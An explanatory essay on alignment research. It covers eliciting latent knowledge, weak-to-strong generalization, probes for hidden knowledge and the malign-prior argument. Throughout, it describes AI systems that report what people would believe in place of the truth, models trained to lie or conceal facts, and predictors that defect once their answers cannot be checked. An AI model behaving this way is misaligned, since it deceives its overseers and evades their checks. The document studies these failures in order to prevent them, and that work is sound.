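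The relative size of the human simulator and the direct translator also affects which one a model learns. The human simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world, while the direct translator only has to define each human concept in the predictor's terms. If the predictor records what is at each position in space, "the diamond is in the vault" has a short definition, since the translator can check the positions inside the vault. Christiano and colleagues point out that the definition may get longer if the predictor represents atoms or fields instead. The human model stays the same size, so the human simulator could eventually become the simpler of the two. If so, a much larger model may not report honestly even if today's model does.

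A commenter on *a naive alignment strategy* added that many wordings can express the same correct answer, so even an honest model has to predict which one people would use. Christiano agreed that copying people's answers was therefore a poor training target. He suggested asking people only when one answer is unambiguously worse than another, and penalising the model only in those cases. This would also reduce the advantage the human simulator gets from small mistakes, though he thinks the idea still has many problems.

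### Reasons to expect honest answers

The honest rule could be the natural one to learn. The predictor has already computed what happened to the diamond, so a translator only needs to look up the result, while a human simulator has to infer what a person watching the video would believe. A penalty on computing time might therefore favour the honest rule. Christiano and colleagues object that this fails if the reasoning in the training cases is easy, because looking up the answer then saves little time. They leave open whether developers could build training cases that make the honest rule clearly faster to compute.

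Another possible approach is to reward a reporter that uses only the early stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor may work out that a thief takes the diamond before it works out the rest of the video, so an honest reporter could stop sooner than one that predicts what people will believe. But suppose the thief first rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, its computation determines what people will believe, but not yet whether the theft will happen. A reporter that answers as soon as either is determined will finish before the honest reporter and say the diamond is safe.

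Another check compares answers across cases. If two plans are nearly identical but the tampering is visible in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that one is probably simulating people. Developers could penalise such inconsistencies, but a reporter might learn to make its answers look consistent. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a similar problem with a proposal to reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state. The reporter could use that state as a random seed to pick one of the stories that people would find compatible with the video.

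These counterexamples are a good reason not to assume that honesty will generalize, but they don't show how often it will fail to. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one conceivable case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want a method that still works for systems much more capable than any that people can test. Christiano wrote in *a naive alignment strategy* that a large fraction of the optimists he had met in machine learning expected smart enough models to generalize honestly, while many alignment researchers were very sceptical of the whole project. He disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

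### A test with French

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed experiments to test which side of this dispute is right. A language model like GPT-3 predicts both English and French sentences, so it must have learned something about French grammar, the meanings of French words, and tone. Developers who speak no French could check its answers about the first two with a grammar book and a dictionary. They would train it on those questions, ask it in English whether a French speaker sounds angry or sad, and then have bilingual people grade the answers.

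He guessed that the model would fail if developers trained it only on grammar and definitions. He was more hopeful if they also trained it to give plausible answers about tone. Someone who knows no French can still reject "*en colère* means angry" as an answer to whether the author sounds angry or sad, because it doesn't answer the question. The model would then have to tell the truth or bluff well. Since it already had to tell the truth about grammar, the easiest way to answer questions about tone might be to tell the truth there too.

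A commenter on *experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result at over 80%, arguing that training a model to be plausible produces answers that are plausible but not necessarily correct. Christiano replied that each new check rules out more ways of being wrong, until only a few isolated ways of answering remain, including telling the truth. The commenter doubted that the remaining ways were isolated, because a model could be slightly or very inaccurate and still pass every check. Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%.

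He also thought that GPT-3 was too weak to learn the instrumental policy, so success would have ruled out ordinary failures of generalization but not the failure he feared most. The test also favours honesty, because honest answers about French are close to text that models see in pretraining and convincing nonsense is not. He suggested StarCraft players that explain their games as a fairer test, provided that the model had no pretraining data about the game.

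The same commenter raised a more basic objection, that there may be few or no important questions that people can never answer. Methods such as amplification could help people reach answers that they can check. Christiano usually works on such methods himself but thinks they are inadequate in some cases. He and his colleagues suggest one involving AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training a future version to predict those shapes might take far fewer resources than training a system that could also explain them. People could then choose between an explanation they could check and a prediction that took fewer resources but that they could not check. How often this would happen is an open question, and the importance of premise 4 depends heavily on the answer.

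### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced people with small models. They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers, then used its imperfect answers to fine-tune a much larger model from the GPT-4 family, and compared the result with a copy of the larger model that had trained on correct answers. They measured the share of the gap that the student recovered:

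$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct answers}-\text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that imitates its teacher perfectly recovers none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | A change that helped |
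|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students; about 25% with the smallest teacher | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers: nearly 80% with the smallest teacher |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest teachers; sometimes above 40% when the models were closer in size | Using a chain of models, each of which trains a slightly larger one |
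| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies, without the preferences: roughly 10 to 20 points more |

These results give the optimists some support. The students almost always beat their teachers, and larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes, although Burns and colleagues had trained them to copy. But students did worst on the preference task, the closest of the three to how developers train chatbots, and none of the changes worked in every setting.

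The experiment is less informative about the human simulator, because it made copying the teacher unusually hard. In pretraining, the students had learned to predict what people write rather than to imitate small language models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that future models will probably be very good at predicting people and may give the answers a person would give. They also note that the pretraining text probably included questions much like the test questions. To check whether this explained the students' success, they had AlexNet, an early image classifier, train a network that had learned from photos without seeing any labels. The student did significantly better than AlexNet, even though it had not learned the ability from other people's labels. But people can label photos, so this experiment doesn't cover questions beyond human ability either.

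More training also pushed the students towards copying their teachers. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited data should copy its teacher perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student beats its teacher by at least the amount by which they disagree, and recommends against training too long on the weak teacher's answers. The human simulator would hardly disagree with its human teachers, so its guaranteed improvement would be close to zero.

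### Finding the answer a model does not give

Another approach looks for the answer in a model's internal activity instead of in what it says. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high, so he agrees that 32 + 45 = 87. They did this with eight language models and 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

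Mallen and colleagues then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on Alice's easiest questions. On those questions the model's output was also the correct answer, so a probe could learn to find the correct answer or to find whatever the model was about to output. Bob's hardest questions separate these two rules. They scored each probe by AUC, the measure that Zech and colleagues used for x-rays. The best kind of probe averaged 0.79 on Bob's hardest questions. Probes trained on Bob's wrong answers scored 0.53 there, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hardest questions, so the best kind recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

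This result favours the honest rule, and of these experiments it comes closest to testing the choice between the two reporters. It varied by layer, with probes usually finding the correct answer in the network's middle layers but sometimes following Bob in later ones. On a set of science questions, the best kind of probe recovered only 40% of the gap. Two other methods, which search without labels for an internal pattern that treats a statement and its negation consistently, recovered 54% when they used only the easy questions. Being able to use all the questions should have been their advantage, but when they did, they recovered 15% and 36%.

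The test still cannot show whether a pattern represents what is true or what an expert would say. People know the answer to every question in it, so both patterns would have earned the same score. Mallen and colleagues explain that they could not have used questions that experts really struggle with, because they would have had no correct answers to mark against. Any test that scores individual answers has the same limitation, which is the main reason these experiments cannot settle the question.

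Later studies have used more realistic hidden knowledge, but still ask questions whose answers the researchers know. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact, such as that the user is female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to reveal the fact was to write the beginning of the model's reply and let it continue. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested ways to stop models from stating things they believe to be false, and found that general training against deception and prompts encouraging honesty worked best.

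Two proposals use the model's internal states. *MechELK* (2026) locates internal features that carry knowledge, tests whether they affect the model's behaviour, and then strengthens them. It reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second character within the model to report what the model knows, in the hope that access to the model's internal states will help this character do better than an outside decoder.

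To show that a model's answer doesn't match what it knows, researchers need independent evidence of what it knows. To get this evidence for the factual lies in a collection of about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families, Anthropic researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then applied pressure and checked whether it contradicted its first answer. This works well on a model that changes its answer under pressure, but a human simulator would pass the test because it would give the believable answer both times.

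### Letting people answer the hard questions

If easy training cases cannot separate the two reporters, developers could try to get correct answers to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. The operator knows which of, say, 100 possible software flaws they used, while an observer may think of only three others and conclude that nothing is wrong. A reporter that copies observers would get these cases wrong. But a reporter that checked all 100 flaws on a person's behalf would get them right and still miss an attack based on a fact that no person knows.

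They therefore consider imitative generalization, because the search for Z could supply the facts people need to answer the hard questions themselves. A network would then copy those people's answers, and the developers would not have to hope that a reporter trained on easy questions extends the honest rule to hard ones. Copying people would be what the developers wanted, provided Z gave those people enough information.

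Suppose certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt the camera's memory because of an undiscovered fact about transistors. Anyone can check the camera's past videos, so the search can score a passage explaining the fact by how much it helps people predict those videos. If the passage raises the probability people give to what happened from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of 50 strange videos, it gains 50 × ln 9, or about 110 points. It loses only about 14 points if people at first thought it a million times less plausible than a text without it. Labellers who have read the highest-scoring text will not trust the camera when a plan creates those conditions, even though the video looks perfect.

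This approach is vulnerable when the predictor knows something that Z leaves out. People would then give the believable answer in good faith, and the network would learn it from them. Christiano and colleagues also argue that, in the worst case, the best account of the videos might contain nothing that people recognise as a diamond, a problem discussed in "How good human priors are".

Christiano later wrote in *a naive alignment strategy* that Z may sometimes need neural networks to translate between a model's internal states and human language, and that this brings back many of the problems of training on easy questions. Developers would have to train such a translator on passages whose meaning people can already check, and a translator that writes what people expect to read could fit those passages as well as an honest one.

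## The argument that the universal prior is malign

The human simulator gives false answers only because people would believe them. Christiano's other argument for premise 4 concerns false answers that somebody chooses. The universal prior covers every pattern a computer could produce, including simulated worlds with inhabitants. Christiano's 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?* argues that such inhabitants could end up steering the predictions of anyone who reasoned from that prior. Researchers call a prior with this flaw malign. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument more fully. The argument concerns an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, so its implications for neural networks are a separate question, which the next section covers.

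### Weighting every program by its length

The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, starts from a universal programming language, one in which people can write any program whatever. Each program is a string of bits, and a program *p* of ℓ(*p*) bits has weight 2 to the power −ℓ(*p*), so every extra bit halves its weight. The probability of a string *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output U(*p*) begins with *x*:

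$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\;U(p)\text{ begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

To predict what follows 0101, a reasoner compares the weight of the programs whose output begins 01010 with the weight of those whose output begins 01011. Each program is a hypothesis about where the data come from, and its weight before the data arrive depends only on its length, not its running time. A short program that simulates an entire universe to print one page can therefore have a lot of weight.

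*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines the prior slightly differently, as a mixture of all the prediction methods σ₁, σ₂ and so on that a computer can at least approximate. Method *i* has weight 2 to the power −K(*i*), where K(*i*) is the length of the shortest program that prints the number *i*. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. The mixture makes it easy to see why the prior is universal. Every computable method Q is somewhere in the mixture and no term in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as Q's own term:

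$$P(x)\ \ge\ c\,Q(x)\quad\text{for every string }x,\qquad c=2^{-K(Q)}$$

If a predictor's loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that came up, this inequality means that P's total loss exceeds Q's by at most log₂(1/*c*) bits, however long the data. If a computable source produces the data, P's predictions become accurate with enough observations.

The size of *c* matters much more when there is little data. If *c* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, P may lose 1,000 bits more than a predictor that is always right. P could give the correct answer a probability of about one in a thousand on 100 occasions, since each such mistake loses 10 bits. The inequality does not restrict when the mistakes happen, so they could all come when somebody is relying on the answer. Xu guesses that any program consistent with what people would know when making an important decision is at least a million bytes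 long. That would raise the limit on this extra loss to at least 8 million bits, though the reasoner would already have incurred much of it while learning about the world.

The guarantee is also weaker for a reasoner that acts as well as predicts. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a universal prior to choose actions. AIXI does not explore enough to correct its prior, so a bias in the prior can last indefinitely. In the paper's simplest example, an agent with a finite lifetime and a badly chosen universal prior regards all actions as equally good.

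### A better prior inside a worse one

Christiano imagines a clumsy programming language in which programmers must type every character ten times for a program to do anything. The language is still universal, so anyone can write a 1,000-character program in it directly by typing 10,000 characters. They can also write an interpreter, a program that runs code in a better language. If the interpreter is 200 characters long, it takes 2,000 characters in the clumsy language, and the code that follows it takes only its ordinary length.

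| Length of the program in the better language | Cost written directly | Cost through the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | 1,000 | 2,100 |
| 222 characters | 2,220 | 2,222 |
| 1,000 characters | 10,000 | 3,000 |

The two routes break even at about 222 characters, where 10*n* equals 2,000 + *n*. At 1,000 characters, the interpreter saves 7,000 characters. Even if each character were only one bit, the indirect route would have 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of the direct one. Someone who starts from the clumsy prior and sees enough complicated data will therefore end up using the better language's prior.

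Xu's version uses Python with every character typed ten times. Python's built-in command for running any text as a program serves as the interpreter. If this clumsy Python had safety checks that ordinary Python lacked, nearly all the shortest programs would get around them.

An intelligent agent, unlike an interpreter, has goals, but it could also supply a better prior than "some random program". Even an agent that knew nothing about physics could work out that its world must be able to contain it, and give more weight to worlds in which its choices matter. These considerations would rule out the great majority of programs. If a short program simulates a world containing such an agent, the ideal reasoner's predictions could depend on what that agent chooses to print.

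### How agents could gain control

Suppose people feed the data from a camera to an ideal reasoner that uses the Solomonoff prior, then make an important decision based on its predictions. The ordinary explanation of the data is a program that simulates our universe and reads off what reaches the camera. The malignity argument says that a different explanation will win:

1. Some very short programs simulate universes in which agents with goals evolve and spread.
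2. Some of these agents realise that their universe has weight in the prior, and take control of a part of it that a short program might print out.
3. They work out where people elsewhere use the prior for important decisions, and print the data that those people will already have seen.
4. At a decisive moment they print something else, which leads those people to do what the agents want.
5. Describing all this takes fewer bits than describing the camera in our own universe, so the agents end up with most of the weight.

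Xu gives the choice of which program to write and run next as an example of a decision worth influencing. Agents who controlled that choice could get people to write a program that runs those agents in our universe.

### Do short programs contain agents who can reach the output?

The best evidence for the first claim is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Xu lists programs for it of 6, 32, 39 and 96 bytes in different languages, and estimates that the shortest contains about 4 bytes of information. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 bytes for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals. His final estimate for a universe with agents is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

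The rules of the game are short, but the size of the starting pattern is a guess. Patterns of 10 cells can grow forever, and a 12-cell pattern in a variant of the game copies itself, but neither comes close to intelligent life. Choosing the 6-byte program also makes a big difference, because a program 90 bytes longer has 2⁷²⁰ times less weight. Xu justifies this choice by arguing that agents can concentrate on people whose programming language happens to describe the agents' universe briefly. He also points out that the argument needs only one suitable universe, even if most are too complicated or contain nobody who is interested.

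Agents must also control what the program prints. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and 0 otherwise. People could control this output by moving iron, but they could not discover that such a program was running, because nothing inside a simulated universe depends on what the program prints. They would have to list the simplest ways a program could read their universe and send signals through several at once. In the Game of Life, the simplest reading probably starts at the first tick, long before anyone has evolved.

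Christiano replies, according to Xu, that the ordinary explanation has the same problem. A program that prints a camera's data also has to start at a particular moment, then find one planet and one device on it. Agents who signal from places that are easy to describe may well be easier to read than an ordinary camera. This is a good reply, since only the relative lengths of the two explanations matter, but having to guess still reduces the agents' share of the prior. If their signals match only one in a thousand of the programs that simulate their universe, they lose about 10 bits.

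### Do the agents know whom to mislead?

No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly, because that would require knowing what every possible program eventually prints. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a 2024 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, uses this fact against the third claim. Agents inside a program can compute only what programs can compute, so they cannot use the exact prior or simulate anyone who does. It is therefore unclear what it means for them to search for universes where people use it.

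A reply to that post argues that understanding a method well enough to control its results often takes much less computing power than running it. This seems right, since a person can predict that a calculator will say 10⁵⁰ is larger than 10⁴⁹ without doing the arithmetic. But nostalgebraist's point also applies to the victims. If our universe is computable, nobody here can use the exact prior either, so both sides would be using approximations. The argument would then depend on what those approximations have in common with the ideal, which we can't learn from the ideal case alone.

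Agents may also decide that influencing the prior is not worth the effort. They would have to simulate other universes, and Xu concedes that this takes a lot of computation if people's use of the prior depends on fine details of their history. But he argues that the computation needed is roughly fixed while the number of universes to influence is large, and that some universes will have much more computing power than others. He also suggests that people everywhere might recognise the danger and refuse to make decisions with the prior, in which case nobody would gain by trying to influence it.

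### Would betrayal cost extra bits, or cancel out?

One objection to the fourth claim is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then predicts falsely must be longer than one that always predicts correctly, since it needs an instruction to switch. This objection works if somebody wrote the lie into the program. Xu replies that the programs in the argument contain only physics, a starting state and a way of reading the output, and the agents decide when to lie. A short program can produce complicated behaviour without describing it. For example, a program for our whole universe could be shorter than one for the Earth alone, because the universe may have had a much simpler starting state.

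Agents in different universes will want different things, but Xu doubts that their influence would cancel out, because a program's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple universe may dominate any particular decision. If 100 universes were evenly matched, each could act with a probability of 1%, so most attempts would face little opposition. Even if their influence did cancel out, the prediction would still be wrong. Suppose an event has a 99% chance of happening, honest programs hold 10% of the weight, and agents holding the other 90% are evenly split between predicting that it will happen and that it won't. The combined prediction is then 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.5, or about 55%.

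### Counting the bits

The argument depends most on the claim that the agents cost fewer bits. Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025) calls our universe Predictoria and the agents' universe Adversaria. Wyeth quotes an accounting by Wei Dai, who assumes that both universes have the same physics but may start in different states. The shortest program for each then has three parts:

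| What the program describes | Real Predictoria | Predictoria inside a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | The same | The same |
| The starting state | Predictoria's | Adversaria's |
| Where to look | Predictoria's planet | One simulation in Adversaria |

If the two starting states are equally simple and a simulation is as easy to find as the real Predictoria, each simulation has about as much weight as the real planet. Suppose Adversaria has colonised its universe and runs a trillion simulations. Together they have about a trillion times the weight of the real Predictoria, a lead of 40 bits. Wei Dai adds that the simulators could stop each simulation soon after interfering with it and start a new one from an untouched copy. The simulations' combined weight would then not fall as Predictoria's people made more observations.

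Adding simulations helps only up to a point, because all the places that a program could read within one universe share a fixed total of weight, and simulations gain only by taking a larger share. If the real planet is one of 10³⁰ places that are equally easy to describe, locating it takes about 100 bits. If a trillion of those places are simulations, locating one of them, no matter which, takes about 60. Once simulations filled most of the places, adding more would have almost no effect.

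Choosing which people to simulate gives the agents another advantage. An ordinary explanation has to locate one camera among all the things that anybody could record. The agents care only about people who use a version of the prior that favours the agents' own universe, and only about important decisions. Xu guesses that one universe in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable version, and that one decision in a thousand is important. These guesses, along with his 2 bytes for the reading instruction and Christiano's example of a strategy that a civilisation adopts with a probability of one in a thousand, give the following balance if the two universes are otherwise equally simple:

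| Item | Change in the agents' lead |
|---|---|
| They consider only people whose version of the prior favours them | +20 to +30 bits |
| They consider only important decisions | +10 bits |
| The program must read a place that they control | −16 bits |
| Only one civilisation in a thousand tries | −10 bits |
| Total | +4 to +14 bits |

A lead of 4 bits means odds of 16 to 1 in favour of the agents, and 14 bits means about 16,000 to 1. If the reading instruction took 50 bits instead of 16, the agents would be 20 to 30 bits behind, with at most a millionth of the ordinary explanation's weight. Nobody has measured these quantities, and a plausible change to one guess reverses the result. The fifth claim is therefore possible, but the evidence does not show that it is likely.

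A program might also get the agents' advantage without involving agents or their goals, by drawing its output directly from the data that people feed to this prior before important decisions. Christiano thinks this program would be longer, because describing a prior within its own language usually takes more bits than describing a simple universe where somebody will work out that prior. Whether the prior is malign thus depends partly on which of the two programs is shorter, and nobody has written either one.

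### Why Wyeth changed his mind

Wyeth used to reject the argument because he thought the prior handled evidence properly, so if it gave serious weight to being in a simulation, people should too. He changed his mind partly because people know things about a reasoner that the Solomonoff prior doesn't assume. They know that anything making predictions about our universe is part of that universe, and that somebody probably built the predictor to make decisions. Under the Solomonoff prior, the data could just as well come from inside a star or a random cloud of dust.

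An ordinary explanation therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. The simulators only simulate decision-makers, so their explanation can leave out most of this information. Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design, in which somebody is surprised to be a thinking being instead of a rock and concludes that a thinking creator must have wanted them to exist. He thinks Solomonoff induction would give this kind of argument more weight than people should.

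A reviewer of Xu's post makes a similar diagnosis but expects the problem to be more general. The reviewer calls a reasoner "cartesian" if its hypotheses are directly about its own observations, so that each one must explain why the reasoner sees the world from one particular place. In the reviewer's story, wizards summon a powerful being to save their world. The being easily understands the world's physics but cannot explain why it is the one the wizards summoned rather than a milkmaid in some village. It could explain this if simulators were paying special attention to the summoned being, so it concludes that it is probably in their simulation and starts serving them. The reviewer thinks any sufficiently powerful cartesian reasoner that prefers simple explanations could do the same. A commenter doubted that any argument of this kind could make them more than 95% confident, because they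 would remain unsure whether it was the right way to think.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, by the researcher Jessica Taylor, explains why it might not be enough to build a reasoner that expects somebody to be running it. Suppose alien civilisations build many reasoners of the same kind, give each of them data like ours, and follow the data with messages of their own choosing. Most reasoners that have seen such data would then be run by aliens, so ours would be right to expect an alien message. Taylor adds that the aliens could do this without simulating anything, by turning spare planets into "zoos" that look like the Earth and using tiny robots to influence what people there do.

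### The same argument without Solomonoff

David Matolcsi thinks the details about program length mostly cause confusion (*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, 2024). He imagines a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts what people will observe. Humanity is in a dispute with neighbouring aliens, and it asks the Oracle how likely its President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in to the aliens' demands.

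By ordinary reasoning, war would go well. But the Oracle reasons that a short simulation containing only an Oracle and its observations would take very little compute, and that civilisations wanting to influence real Oracles might run millions of them. It concludes that it is probably in one. It also judges that the aliens' values are more common than human values among possible simulators. It therefore expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President after surrender and a dissatisfied one after war, so it tells humanity to surrender.

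Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Oracle is 99% sure it is in a simulation. In the real world, the President would have a 90% chance of approving of war and a 20% chance of approving of surrender. In a simulation, the President always approves of surrender and never of war. The Oracle then gives war a 0.9% chance of approval and surrender a 99.2% chance.

The bad advice has two causes. First, the Oracle's probabilities may be right for the Oracle but wrong for the people who consult it. A farmer on the disputed border, whose life is full of detail, has good reason to think he is not in a low-compute simulation that contains only an Oracle. Second, the people ask for a probability when they should weight it by the stakes. If the decision affects a billion times as much in the real world as in a simulation, the 1% chance of being in the real world counts for about ten million times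 as much as the 99% chance of being in a simulation. With this weighting, war scores almost exactly 90% and surrender 20%.

Matolcsi regards the failure to weigh stakes as the larger cause. Weighting by stakes is a sensible way to act on uncertain beliefs, but somebody has to specify the stakes. Taylor is pessimistic about weighting predictions by importance, because the designers would have to know which parts of the universe matter before their reasoner had learned anything about it. If they overvalued some region of space, aliens could give their zoo planets access to it and so gain more weight in the reasoner's predictions. A commenter on Taylor's post suggested that an agent with the right goals would do the weighting by itself, but added that an agent that learned its goals by observing people would still be vulnerable, since the simulators could corrupt its predictions about those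 people.

Matolcsi's version shows that the malignity argument does not depend on Game of Life programs or uncomputable sums. It does require the reasoner to believe that simulations like its own are very common and that it can guess what the simulators want. Several commenters rejected the second assumption because simulators with opposite aims seem equally possible. Matolcsi answered that nearly all simulators would gain if people handed power to an AI that worked out the simulators' values and served them. But he has little confidence in the details and doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term.

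### Is a reasoner that believes in simulation under attack?

Wyeth's original objection still has some force. If most reasoners with exactly these observations really are in simulations, a reasoner that expects interference has made no mistake. A commenter on his post called this a trade, in which the simulators reward the reasoner for serving them and it reasonably accepts. But the commenter said the trade becomes a swindle if the prior gives the simulators' universe a few orders of magnitude too much weight. The reasoner would then give up a great deal in the real world for rewards it should have thought unlikely. Its observations might not correct the mistake in time, because the real world and the simulation look the same until the decisive moment.

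On this view, whether the simulators are attacking depends on whether the prior is right, and a difference of a few bits can settle the question. We have little reason to think the Solomonoff prior is right to within a few bits, because what counts as simple depends on the language, as with green and grue. The weights given by any two universal languages agree up to a constant factor, but Xu stresses that the factor can be large. *The Wrong Razor* (2026) proves that, for a finite set of hypotheses, any prior that gives each one some weight is within a factor of two of a prior based on description length in some encoding. Agents with a short description in one encoding may therefore have a long one in another.

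This considerably weakens Wyeth's original objection, because people have no reason to accept a conclusion that follows from an arbitrary choice of code. It also weakens the malignity argument, which works only if the chosen code favours the agents.

Some commenters on Wyeth's post thought a better decision theory would solve the problem. The simulators gain only if the reasoner gives in, so they would have no reason to simulate a reasoner with a firm policy of ignoring them. Others answered that a reasoner has to choose its actions using its beliefs, and that malign hypotheses look to it like ordinary beliefs about the world. A policy of ignoring simulators also requires a way to recognise which hypotheses involve them.

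Threats would be harder to disprove than promises. According to a reply in the same discussion, a reasoner who obeys in return for a reward will notice when the reward does not come, but one who obeys out of fear of punishment never learns whether the punishment was real. This resembles the problem with AIXI, whose prior can keep it from trying the actions that would prove the prior wrong.

### Wyeth's obstacles

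Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he lists many ways it could fail. Adversaria has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there without the program specifying it. That life probably has to appear fairly early, because specifying a very late time may take too many bits, as the researcher Abram Demski pointed out to him. The inhabitants must care a great deal about influencing other universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake, and they must have a lot of computing power. They may also have to coordinate with other universes like theirs. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple, and it must be able to reason about Adversaria.

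In the balance of bits above, each further condition that only one universe in four meets would reduce the agents' lead by 2 bits. Two such conditions would erase a lead of 4 bits, and seven would erase a lead of 14.

Wyeth also expects the threat to fade with time. A program that includes the agents' interference must specify when it happens, and this adds little to the program's length only if the moment is easy to describe. Fewer than 2²⁰ moments, about a million, have descriptions shorter than 20 bits. Such moments become rarer as time passes, and a reasoner that keeps seeing no interference at them will eventually conclude that it is not in that kind of simulation. But this could take many years, and the important decisions might come first.

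Overall, he guesses that the prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and he is unsure whether the question is purely academic. This seems fair, since the argument is coherent but holds only if several uncertain quantities have the right values.

The debate has moved little since then. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists nothing newer than Wyeth's post of April 2025, although an editor revised the page in February 2026. Recent academic work has instead questioned the prior itself. Sterkenburg (2026) argues that Solomonoff's approach does not meet the reasonable demand that a universal predictor be computable. He also criticizes the claims that it justifies Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, and that it is an ideal for machine learning. If he is right, a malign Solomonoff prior would be a defect of one formalism and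 would not show how good reasoners behave. Matolcsi's Oracle would still be vulnerable, because it does not depend on that formalism.

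## Whether the malign-prior argument applies to neural networks, and whether a human prior answers it

Nobody runs Solomonoff induction, so the malign-prior argument matters for safety only if something like it applies to the networks engineers train. In a 2020 post on better priors as a safety problem, Christiano argued that it does, because a network is also a very broad learner, whose weights can be set to run an enormous variety of programs. Some of those programs may themselves learn from evidence, with better assumptions than the network's inductive bias, and training may find one of them.

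He starts by doubting his own case. A poor prior makes networks need more data and generalize in ways people would not endorse, but if networks are what works, everybody will use them, and safe and dangerous systems will share the handicap. He therefore needs a reason why a poor prior would hurt people more than it hurts dangerous systems.

### A learner inside the learner

Suppose a network learns to predict a billion words of text. It could store regularities one at a time, or its weights could implement a reasoner that forms hypotheses about whoever wrote the text, checks them against the words so far and predicts the next one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that specifying the reasoner takes 10 million bits and that it reduces loss by 0.1 bits per word. The total reduction equals those 10 million bits after 100 million words and exceeds them by 90 million after a billion. Christiano's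 general condition is that the reasoner be simple compared with how improbable the data are under the learner's own prior. Complicated data and long training make this condition easier to satisfy.

Christiano expects the simplest good reasoners to have goals, at least in the sense of trying to predict well, because an agent with time to think can improve on arbitrary starting assumptions. This step is weaker than the previous one, because the interpreter in his example of the clumsy programming language also supplied a better prior and had no goals. A network could likewise learn to update well on evidence without learning anything that resembles a goal.

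If the predictor does have goals, one of the two dangers Christiano sees is bad generalization, where the predictor tries to give good answers but judges them by a simple standard, as the human simulator does. This is why he thinks the handicap is unequal, since an agent with an easily measured goal may never need answers to the questions nobody can check.

The other danger is defection, where a predictor whose goal is unrelated to prediction predicts well for as long as that serves the goal. Once nobody can check its predictions, it may do something catastrophic. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that such a predictor might know the answers to uncheckable questions and even give them correctly for a while. Better labels would help against bad generalization but would not expose a predictor that already gives the right labels to serve its own goal.

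Christiano considers both dangers huge obstacles in theory. He is unsure how serious they are in practice, but sees a reasonable chance that they will matter.

### What a network shares with a search over programs

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) proves similar limits on prediction error for a search over programs and for a network. The search starts with equal weight on every program of exactly *N* bits. A program that needs only *K* bits can have any values in the remaining *N* − *K* bits, so it appears 2ᴺ⁻ᴷ times. If *N* is 100, a 20-bit program appears 2⁸⁰ times and a 30-bit program 2⁷⁰ times, so the shorter one has 1,024 times the weight, even though no explicit rule in the search favors short programs.

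A network's prior has the same character. If every setting of the weights is equally probable at the start, a behaviour that many settings produce has a high prior. Bushnaq considers an ideal Bayesian learner that updates over all the settings, and compares it with any single network *w* that predicts well. Over *n* examples,

$$\text{loss of the learner}\ \le\ \text{loss of }w\;+\;n\varepsilon\;+\;\log_2\frac{V}{V_\varepsilon(w)}$$

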